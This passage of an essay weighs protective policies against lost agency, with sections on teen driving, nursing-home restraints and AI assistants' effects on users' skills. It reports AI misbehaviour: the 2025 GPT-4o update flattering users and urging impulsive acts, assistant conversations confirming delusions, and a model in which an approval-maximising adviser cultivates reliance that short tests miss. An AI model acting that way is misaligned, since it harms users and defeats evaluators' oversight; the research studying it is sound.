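| 5 | 77.4 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +11.0 |
| 6 | 73.5 | 5.3 | −0.3 | +10.7 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 8.0 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| 11 | 56.9 | 8.6 | −3.6 | −1.1 |
| 20 | 35.8 | 12.8 | −7.8 | −56.2 |

The yearly balance turns negative in year 6 and the running total in year 11. Reviewers would approve the policy after five years, because every year up to then had a gain.

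The discount rate matters much less here than the horizon. At 3% the running total turns negative in year 12, and at 7% in year 13. If the policy ran forever, an evaluator would approve it only at a discount rate above 18.75%.

Ending the policy is also harder than never starting it. Suppose officials reconsider in year 10, and that practice would restore a tenth of the lost points each year once the protection stopped. If they ended the policy, the person would lose 12.2 units in year 11, 5 from the danger she again faces and 7.2 from the agency she has not yet regained. If they continued it, she would lose 8.6. Ending the policy would cause about 6 units more harm than keeping it over the next five years, and would not reduce total harm until year 18. Officials who look five years ahead would therefore keep a policy they should not have adopted.

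These conclusions depend on the invented numbers. If the stock shrank by 2% a year, the running total would stay positive until year 29. If each lost point subtracted less than 0.05 units a year, even losing all her agency would not outweigh the protection. The policy would be worth keeping forever if it left her enough practice to hold the stock above 75 points. This last result may be the most useful, because adding some practice to a protective policy is often easier than abolishing it.

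### Teenage drivers

Graduated driver licensing is probably the closest real case. American states give drivers under 18 a full licence only in stages. They must first drive under supervision, and can then drive unsupervised with limits on night driving, young passengers, or both. Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall compared quarterly fatal crashes across all fifty states and Washington, D.C., from 1986 to 2007. The table shows their adjusted results for programmes with both restrictions, from the abstract in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011). A ratio of 1 means the same rate of fatal crashes as with no programme.

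| Age | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 17 | 0.91 | 0.83–1.01 |
| 18 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.23 |
| 19 | 1.05 | 0.98–1.13 |
| 16 to 19 together | 0.97 | 0.92–1.03 |

An evaluator of graduated driver licensing who looked only at 16-year-olds would see fatal crashes fall by about a quarter, but one who followed drivers to the age of 19 could not be confident of any fall. MDedge's *Graduated Driver Licensing Cuts Younger Teens' Fatal Crashes* reports that programmes of all strengths were associated with an estimated 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 1,086 more among 18-year-olds.

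They suggested that lack of practice might be the cause. A supervised learner shares the driving with an adult, and cannot learn what it means to be fully responsible for a car until she drives alone. Under these programmes she starts driving alone at least six months later, so she has less solo experience by 18.

A rival hypothesis, described by the AAA Foundation (2018), is that some teenagers wait until 18 to apply, because most states' rules then no longer cover them, and so would start with no experience. Foss, Masten and Martell (2014), in *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure*, found that people who got their licence at 18 had many injury crashes in the first year, which fits this explanation. If restricted drivers lack solo practice, states could allow them more of it, but if teenagers are waiting to avoid the rules, states could extend the rules to older beginners.

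The increase at 18 may not be real. *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) combined 14 studies and found that crashes fell by 16% at age 16 and 11% at 17, with no reliable change at 18 or 19. Masten led both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. The meta-analysis also covered non-fatal crashes, and fatal ones are a small and unusual subset. The combined evidence supports the early reduction in crashes well but leaves the later increase doubtful.

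### Restraints in nursing homes

Nursing homes have long used belts, bed rails and chairs with fixed tables to stop residents from falling. John Engberg, Nicholas Castle and Daniel McCaffrey studied new residents of 740 Pennsylvania homes who had spent their first six months without restraints. They recorded which residents staff began restraining in the next quarter and examined everyone's health in the quarter after that. *Use of physical restraints in nursing homes creates substantial adverse consequences*, a summary of their 2008 paper, reports that restraint was associated with 10% more dependence on others for walking, 5% lower performance in daily activities such as dressing, and 4% lower cognitive performance.

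The study was observational. Staff were more likely to restrain residents who had already fallen or had poor cognition, and these residents might have declined even without restraints. The researchers adjusted for earlier health, but that may not account for all the differences between restrained and unrestrained residents.

The benefit of restraints is even more doubtful than their harm. *Short-term effects of an educational intervention on physical restraint use* cites one finding that 80% of restrained residents in Dutch nursing homes were restrained to prevent falls and injuries, and another that restraints were not associated with a lower risk of either. The review *The Effectiveness of Educational Training or Multicomponent Programs* also concludes that current evidence does not support using restraints to prevent falls. If restraints don't prevent falls or injuries, restraining someone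 for that purpose has no early benefit to weigh against the later loss, and an evaluator should reject it whatever her time horizon or discount rate.

This case also shows that institutions can give up a protective habit. The share of American nursing home residents in restraints fell from 44% in 1989 to about 9% two decades later, after Congress passed a law against their unnecessary use. Carers' attitudes are more mixed than the title of one study, *We usually choose safety over freedom*, suggests. In its focus groups, a nursing assistant said that keeping agitated patients moving came first, because medicated patients fall much more often.

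### Children who go out alone

The share of English primary-school children allowed to walk home from school alone fell from 86% in 1971 to 25% by 2010. Gray, Lancy and Bjorklund (2023) cite these figures in *Decline in Independent Activity* and argue that the loss of independence is a primary cause of the long rise in anxiety and depression among young people. They propose that children who make their own decisions come to believe that they control what happens to them, and that this belief protects them later.

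Their most direct comparison comes from Zurich in the early 1990s. Researchers compared five-year-olds who could play outside unsupervised with five-year-olds in economically similar neighbourhoods where traffic was too heavy for that. The children who could play freely spent twice as much time outdoors, had more than twice as many friends, and had better motor and social skills. Trips to the park with a parent did not make up the difference.

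But the study measured these advantages at age five, so it cannot show whether they lasted. For adult outcomes, Gray and colleagues rely mainly on people's memories of childhood. Unhappy adults may remember their parents as more controlling than they were, and anxious children may have made their parents more protective. Many other things also changed between 1971 and 2010. Gray is also a co-founder of Let Grow, an organisation that campaigns for children's independence. None of this refutes the claim, but the evidence cannot be used to estimate the model's yearly loss of agency. An evaluator would also need to know how many injuries the extra supervision prevented.

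### Mill's bridge and the dignity of risk

Philosophers discuss such policies as cases of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without her consent, solely in the belief that it will do her good. Licensing rules are only partly paternalistic, since teenage drivers also endanger other people.

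In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to step onto a damaged bridge, with no way to warn him. Mill would let a bystander hold him back. A soft paternalist lets him go once it is clear that he knows about the damage and wants to cross anyway, whereas a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Mill also put the burden of proof on those who want to interfere with an adult of sound mind, but on those who oppose interference when it involves a child.

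Soft paternalism usually does little harm to a person's agency because it ends quickly and leaves her better informed. Hard paternalism has no natural end, since the reason for overruling her today may still apply next year, so she can miss more and more practice in making choices. The legal scholar Pope counts the "developmental value of choice" among the four strongest standard objections to hard paternalism.

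Disability advocates have similarly argued that carers who remove every reasonable risk from a person's life also take away some of her dignity and self-respect. They call this idea "dignity of risk", a phrase associated with the American minister Robert Perske. The idea owes something to a club that Bengt Nirje started in Sweden in the late 1960s, in which people with intellectual disabilities planned an outing, went on it, and met afterwards to discuss how it had gone.

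The members of Nirje's club got practice they could use later, but the dignity of risk does not depend on that. A dying woman may want to walk into the garden without help, even though she might fall. She has almost no future in which to use any agency she gains, but many people still think her carers should let her take the walk. If they are right, agency must matter for reasons other than its later benefits.

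### Three views of why agency matters

On one view, agency is valuable only for the welfare it brings. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes a matching argument against paternalism, that a policy of permitting it tends to do more harm than good in the long run. The argument depends on the facts of each case. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds this argument in Mill and replies that it can support only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban. The stock model also takes this instrumental view of agency, since it counts a lost point of agency only through the harm that follows. An evaluator who accepts the view should discount that harm like any other loss of welfare. A short horizon or a high discount rate then greatly reduces the value given to agency, because most of its benefits come late.

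On another view, running one's own life is part of what makes it go well. Mill wrote that a man's way of arranging his existence is best "because it is his own mode". If so, overruling someone harms her at once, and that part of the loss gets almost full weight at any ordinary discount rate. Suppose that in the model each year of being overruled adds a loss of 3 units. The running total then turns negative in year 4, so the five-year review would reject the policy, and would do so at any discount rate below 90%. The weakness of this view is that people differ in how much they mind being overruled, so an evaluator could reach almost any verdict by choosing a figure other than 3.

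Followers of Kant often hold instead that an adult has a claim to make her own decisions, which no amount of welfare can justify overriding. On this view, denying her that choice, even for her own good, treats her merely as a means to that good. Discount rates don't apply to this claim because it isn't counted as part of welfare.

These views differ on motorcycle helmet laws. A helmet law prevents serious injuries and barely reduces a rider's skill, so someone who values agency only as a means has almost no reason to object. Someone who counts agency as part of welfare must weigh the rider's annoyance at being overruled against the injuries prevented, and a Kantian may reject the law outright.

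The idea of a separate claim is less clear when interfering now would protect a person's freedom later. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end all their later choices. An absolute ban on interference seems to permit the sale. Someone who wants to maximize people's autonomy over their lives can forbid it, but must then add up autonomy across dates and decide how much later autonomy counts. Discounting would make forbidding the sale harder to justify, because the interference takes away freedom now and most of the freedom it preserves comes later. A high discount rate can therefore weaken the case for protection as well as strengthen it.

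People might also agree to some protection in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we might accept compulsory seat belts because we know we undervalue future benefits. This reasoning suits people whose preferences reverse as a temptation gets closer. But hypothetical agreement is not consent, and a protector can easily imagine it. Someone who asks a friend to keep her bank card for the evening does consent, so by the definition above her friend is not being paternalistic.

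### When protection preserves agency

The stock model leaves out the damage that many dangers do to agency itself. A brain injury or an addiction can destroy in a year the agency a person built up over decades of practice, and a sixteen-year-old who dies in a crash loses all the agency they would have developed later.

To include this in the model, suppose that without protection there is a yearly chance q that the danger destroys the whole stock. After t years, the unprotected person would have an expected 100 × (1 − q)^t points and the protected person 100 × 0.95^t. Protection therefore preserves more agency at every date if q is above 5%. Few everyday activities are that dangerous, though using some drugs may be. However, the 5% loss applies to protection that stops a whole activity. A seat belt takes away no practice, so even a very small chance of a disabling injury would be enough to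 justify it on grounds of later agency.

Protection can also build skills. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) compared licence applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to complete driver training and a graduated programme, with applicants aged 18 to 24, who did not. The younger group did better in the licence examination. People who apply early may differ in other ways, but the result is some evidence that restrictions on beginners don't always mean lost practice. Not everyone benefits from more practice, either. *Meta-analysis and GRADE profiles of exercise interventions for falls prevention* (Schoberer and Breimaier, 2019) reviewed trials in care homes and found low-confidence evidence that balance exercises reduced falls overall, but exercise seemed to make falls substantially worse among frail residents.

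Appeals to later agency can also excuse neglect, because they promise a benefit that nobody can check for years. A care home that cuts its staff can claim to be encouraging independence, and an absent parent can claim that the child is learning to cope. Protection can also be an excuse. *Understanding Risks in the Care of People With Dementia* lists inadequate staffing among the reasons hospitals give for restraining patients. In either case, it helps to ask whether the person is practising something she can learn, and whether anyone will be there if something goes wrong.

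The danger can sometimes be reduced without restricting the person. In Zurich, the children who could play outside alone lived on streets where the traffic allowed it, and their parents were no braver than other parents.

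## What AI assistants do to users' skills and agency over time

An AI assistant can save a person effort today but leave her with less practice, or it can help her do things she could not do alone. Evidence on which happens has grown quickly since 2025, but most of it covers minutes or weeks of use, and a gradual loss of agency could take years to appear.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

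In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The team calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about the world, makes value judgements that are not really her own, or acts against her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they rated each conversation's potential to disempower, from none to severe.

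| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant supports a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | She leaves moral judgement to it systematically |
| Distorted actions | She hands over some significant decisions | She hands over many decisions in different parts of her life |

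A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The other two kinds were rarer. These rates are low partly because about 40% of use was software development, where fewer than 1% of conversations showed moderate or severe potential of any kind. The figure was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for health.

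These figures do not measure how many people were harmed. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescription and much of what the patient knows about her illness. That gives the doctor the potential to disempower her, but most patients are better off for going. Similarly, a woman who sends a break-up message that Claude wrote may have sent exactly what she meant.

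The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted a message or acted on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgements. They consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so. Claude's ratings could also overstate severity. They were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

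In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment. Approval stayed above average even when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but fell well below average when they had acted on advice and regretted it. Ratings given at the time therefore seem to reflect a harm only if the user has already noticed it. The researchers could not tell whether users would have liked a less disempowering answer even more.

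The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may come from changes in Claude, in how freely people confide in it, or in which users leave ratings.

Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still knows where she is and can go where she wants, so by this standard she is not disempowered. Their ratings cover single conversations, so they cannot show whether users' skills are fading. Finding that out requires testing users without the assistant.

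### Learning with an assistant

In a trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied roughly 1,000 high-school students. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students who could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse in an exam they took without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have recommended the tool. The students who used GPT-4 could have done worse in the exam by learning less than their classmates, without forgetting anything.

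Very brief use of an AI assistant can affect users' skills and persistence. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Grace Liu and colleagues gave 354 people fraction problems. They randomly gave 191 of them an assistant that would supply a solution if they typed "answer?", and everyone also had to solve the same test problems alone. People who had used the assistant did worse on the test and were less persistent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the loss across Liu's trials, which had 1,222 participants, at about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant down to about the 34th percentile of those who had no help. Because the session was so short, some of the loss may come from annoyance at losing the tool rather than from missed learning.

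Adults learning a skill for work can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so on average there was no clear early gain to set against the later loss. A programmer who cannot find errors has trouble telling when the AI's code is wrong, so this loss, unlike forgetting the stars, meets Sharma and colleagues' condition.

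Other trials have found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people under supervision and found that access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

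In many of these studies, results varied with how people used the assistant. In Liu's trials the loss occurred mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints, and in Shen and Tamkin's mainly among developers who delegated the work. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players of a game scored in discs did no better than a comparison group once they lost their assistant, but those who had thought aloud on at least 40% of their turns held 1.78 more discs per game. Participants chose how to use the AI, however, and those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated or more able from the start, so these results don't establish that people only need to use AI in the right way.

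Bastani's trial is better evidence that design matters, because it also tested a tutor built to guide students through the work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that this tutor largely prevented the later loss. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an earlier experiment with 274 participants, found that those given ChatGPT-written help with mathematics problems improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given no help. A mentoring programme for disadvantaged students, described in *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, barred the AI from supplying answers and had it ask about strategy instead. The paper concludes that AI can help students manage their own learning under such rules, but recommends longer follow-up.

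Scores achieved with AI are a poor guide to what someone can do alone. In the disc game, players who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). Players who had used AI also rated their unassisted play as more successful than the comparison group rated its own, although they held barely more discs. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar gap in logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, fewer than they had solved with AI, while people who had never asked solved 3.86. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker puzzlers may have asked more often.

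### Effects over months and years

Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. A gap that remains after six weeks is harder to attribute to annoyance or fatigue.

Longer studies have to rely on people who chose to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. They estimate that after students took up AI, their homework scores rose, but their closed-book exam scores fell and they also did worse in entrance examinations. Because entrance examinations decide which schools a student can attend, some students may have ended up with fewer schools to choose from as well as less knowledge. The study is a working paper, and students who took up AI may have been changing in other ways at the same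 time.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses data from a commercial learning platform covering eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT. It compares problems that AI can easily solve with problems it cannot, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It attributes a fall in both study time and learning to AI. Comparing the two kinds of problem addresses one weakness of the Chinese study, because a general decline in motivation should affect both.

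Even unsupervised AI use does not harm all users' skills equally. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI-influenced practice were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite competitions that ban AI. The paper suggests that these competitions may select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. Strong programmers may also be able to take more shortcuts with less harm to their skills.

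*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of shorter and longer interventions. This is mildly reassuring about interventions of the lengths researchers have tried, but it provides little evidence about the effects of ten years of use.

### Doctors who already had the skill

Using AI may keep students and trainee programmers from learning a skill, and it may also weaken skills that experienced doctors already have. The clearest evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight growths on the screen.

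Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The review notes that differences in patients or season might explain some of the fall.

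In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after the use of AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
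| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegians found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when their unassisted work got worse, so the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether.

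That is plausible, but the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI. If they mostly ignored it, they had little reason to lose their skill. The newer doctors did rely on it, but some performed very few examinations in the last phase, and one performed only 14. They also had about 17 months' more experience by then, which could have hidden a loss. The result is firmer for the experienced group, because its range of plausible effects excludes a drop as large as the main Polish estimate, though not a smaller one.

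How much such a loss matters depends on how often doctors work without AI. Suppose AI raises detection by 7.6 percentage points when it is on, as it did for the newer Norwegian doctors, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. Doctors would then find more growths overall if they used AI in at least 45% of examinations. The two studies counted different growths, so this is only an illustration. For experienced doctors who gain nothing from AI, any loss of skill makes patients worse off however often they use it.

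Denton, Davani and colleagues, in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), report that cancer specialists in a year-long study became more productive early on while their expertise gradually eroded. They give no figures for either change, so readers can't tell when the loss would overtake the gain. They explain that the loss might matter more than its size suggests, because specialists need the same expertise to check what the AI produces. Upol Ehsan and colleagues, in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), call harms of this kind "asymptomatic", meaning that people do not notice them at first.

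### Companionship and loneliness

People also use chatbots for company, and the early benefit is comfort. Denton and colleagues cite several studies in which AI companions eased loneliness, including *AI companions reduce loneliness*, a 2026 paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. Denton and colleagues think the benefits can last for people who already have a moderate circle of friends.

Other studies in their review suggest that downsides appear later. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that flattering AI makes dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that such AI makes users less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict or repair the relationship, and more dependent on the AI. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily follow an AI's personal advice but are no better off for it.

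These results do not contradict one another. A lonely man may feel better tonight because he talked to a chatbot, and be less inclined to ring his brother next month. But the studies measured different things in different people, and people who are less willing to apologise have not necessarily lost friends. Denton and colleagues were also arguing for changes in how developers train AI, so their review is not a neutral summary of the evidence.

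### Users who say they have gained agency

Many regular users would dispute that AI makes them less capable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, using diaries, interviews, and visits to their homes and offices between April and June 2025. Increased agency was the most common experience participants described.

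In some of their stronger examples, AI gave people options they had lacked. A father in Singapore learned enough about autism to judge how good his son's clinicians were, and a flight attendant in Germany became a DJ after AI helped her overcome a gap in her skills. A trial that tests one skill after taking AI away would not measure these new options.

The same people worried about what they might be losing. One American caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. Others feared that they would come to depend on chatbots. Few planned to change their habits, and even serious errors rarely discouraged them. One woman kept using her chatbot after it failed to produce an investor presentation due ten hours later.

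The study included only daily users, so it missed people who had tried AI and given up. Its lead author and several co-authors worked at Google, which sells such a chatbot. More importantly, the study measured how capable people felt. Beacock and colleagues themselves warn that this feeling may not bring real power or lasting ability, and players in the disc game felt more successful without playing significantly better.

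People with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. In Sharma and colleagues' data, vulnerable users were also more likely to have conversations that could disempower them. Someone with nobody else to ask may gain the most from an assistant and be the least able to notice when it misleads her.

### Why good answers can still build up to a loss

A person can also lose power to an adviser that has never given her bad advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later, she follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. Her goals have not changed, and no single answer harmed her.

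Oberman models this with a number ε, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. In the rest she does what she would have done anyway. After each exchange the share changes to

new ε = (1 − f) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and f is how fast reliance fades. The factor (1 − ε) makes reliance grow more slowly when little independence is left. If η and f stay constant, ε settles at η/(η + f).

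Suppose, with invented numbers, that η is 0.1, f is 0.02, and she starts with no reliance on the adviser. She gets 10 welfare units from each decision when she acts alone, and would get none from the worst possible advice. The last column shows the welfare she is guaranteed whatever the adviser recommends.

| Exchanges | Share of decisions that follow the advice | Units she can be sure of |
|---|---|---|
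| 0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 39% | 6.1 |
| 10 | 60% | 4.0 |
| 20 | 77% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 83% | 1.7 |

As long as the advice is good, she still gets at least 10 units every time. A tester who checks the answers one by one will find nothing wrong, because even a message that recommends what she would have done anyway can make her rely on the adviser more. To detect the danger, someone has to measure how her reliance changes over many exchanges.

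Oberman also asks when an adviser that maximises approval would deliberately cultivate reliance. Doing so lowers approval at first and raises it later, so it increases total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough. In his worked example, the best strategy never cultivates reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does so in sessions of sixteen. A switch like this can happen if, for example, flattery lowers approval by 1.45 units in the first round and raises it by 0.1 in each later one. The later gains total 1.4 units over fifteen rounds, which is less than the initial loss, and 1.5 over sixteen, which is more. A company that tested its assistant only in short sessions could therefore miss the behaviour.

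The model is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured η or f for real users. Oberman calls the reliance equation a deliberate caricature. It leaves out the driver who sees an unexpected turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and finds her own way round it. It also assumes that a user's unaided skills never decline, which the experiments on students and doctors put in doubt. If those skills do fade, the user can be sure of even less than the table shows.

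Oberman's driver and the GPS user in Sharma and colleagues' example are in nearly the same position, yet only the driver counts as having lost power, because Oberman measures what a person could still secure if the adviser turned against her. This fits a tradition in political philosophy that considers people unfree when they are at someone's mercy, even if that person is kind. Someone who values agency only for the welfare it brings would also want to know how likely bad advice is. The chance is small for a map that thousands of other drivers use, but harder to judge for an assistant that gives private advice about a marriage.

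### How long researchers have followed users

The longest reported gap between using AI and taking the test in the randomised trials is 45 days, in Barcaui's trial. If agency shrinks by 5% a year, as in the earlier model, a person would lose less than 1% of it in that time, too little for a trial of this size to detect. The losses in these trials are much larger, which suggests that they come mostly from learning people missed rather than from a slow decline in skills. The trials therefore cannot show whether skills also decline slowly.

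None of the studies randomly assigned people to spend years with or without an assistant, and such a trial gets harder to run as assistants become part of ordinary work. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations in isolation, so they could not tell whether someone who asked for one script in March was asking for ten a day by December. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking AI away, but only on one visual skill. No comparable study has measured whether people who let an assistant make decisions about money or relationships can go back to making them on their own, or how long that takes.

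The largest gap in the evidence is about children, because they have the most skills still to learn and would live the longest without any they failed to learn. A child who was ten when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 is now thirteen or fourteen.

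## The time horizons and time preferences AI systems have now

Researchers have not yet followed an assistant's users for many years, and developers do not wait years for results before they train one. Someone who calls an AI system short-sighted may mean that its training algorithm gave later rewards less weight, that its developer stopped collecting feedback too early, or that the finished model prefers earlier benefits when it has to choose. Any of these can be true without the others. (AI researchers also use "time horizon" for the length of task a system can complete, which is a separate matter.)

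### The discount factor in the training algorithm

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that led to higher rewards. A reward may come many steps after the action that earned it, so the algorithm needs a way to add up rewards from different steps. It usually takes a discounted sum:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor for a single step, usually just below 1. If γ is constant, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which programmers use as a rough horizon. When γ is 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. Steps after the first 100 still carry about 37% of the total weight, so the horizon is not a cut-off.

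| γ | Rough horizon | Weight after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A step can be a move in chess, a fraction of a second in a video game, or a fragment of a word in a written reply. If a game-playing program acts ten times a second, 100 steps last ten seconds. A γ of 0.99 therefore discounts future rewards by 1% per step, which is not the same as 1% a year.

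Programmers mostly choose γ for computational reasons, not because they think later rewards matter less. If a task has no natural end, the undiscounted total may be infinite, which is the problem Arrow faced with endless generations. A γ below 1 keeps the total finite. A lower γ also speeds up learning. Many algorithms use the Bellman equation to estimate the value of a situation as the reward received now plus γ times the estimated value of the next situation. In the simplest version, each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so cutting the error to a tenth takes at most 22 rounds when γ is 0.9 and at most 230 when it is 0.99. A lower γ also reduces noise. If rewards vary randomly and independently from step to step, the variance of the discounted sum is almost ten times as large at 0.99 as at 0.9. When a task always ends, as a single written reply does, developers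 can set γ to 1.

The choice of discount factor, γ, affects which strategies training reinforces. Suppose a strategy gives up 1 unit of reward now to gain 10 units after 300 steps. At a γ of 0.99, the later gain counts as 0.49 units, so training discourages the strategy. At 0.999, it counts as 7.4 units, so training encourages it.

But γ does not determine what the finished system will care about. Training produces tendencies that can reach further ahead than the rewards did. A model that gets high scores for sound pension advice learns to recommend saving for forty years, although each score arrived right after the reply. Conversely, a system trained with γ at 1 may learn short-sighted rules of thumb if those were enough to score well. Language models also learn most of what they know by predicting human writing, and that stage of training has no γ.

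*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) gives a small example in which programs had to write a homework report by a deadline. A program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote it on the first day. Other programs learned by imitating choices that a language model had generated for imaginary students. They copied the students' procrastination, so those that imitated students with lower grades wrote the report later.

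### The span over which developers collect feedback

A developer can reward only what it has measured. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. It gives each reply a score R, chosen so that

probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1/(1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training then uses the score as the reward, making high-scoring replies more likely.

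People usually give these ratings soon after reading the replies, and the rating doesn't change if the advice turns out badly six months later. The span of feedback therefore acts as a cut-off, and setting γ to 1 does not extend it, because there is no later reward to weigh. Later harm can lower the score only if the rater foresees it. An expert rating medical advice may well foresee it, but a user who taps thumbs-up in the middle of an argument with her husband probably does not.

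In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that relied too much on users' immediate approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company uses several reward signals to rate a model's replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version, which reached all its intended users on 25 April, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

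OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

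OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said that the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, and that it thought these had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and the account reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up data. The episode therefore supports the claim that immediate approval can pull a model away from what its developer wants, but it does not show that the thumbs-up data would have done this on its own.

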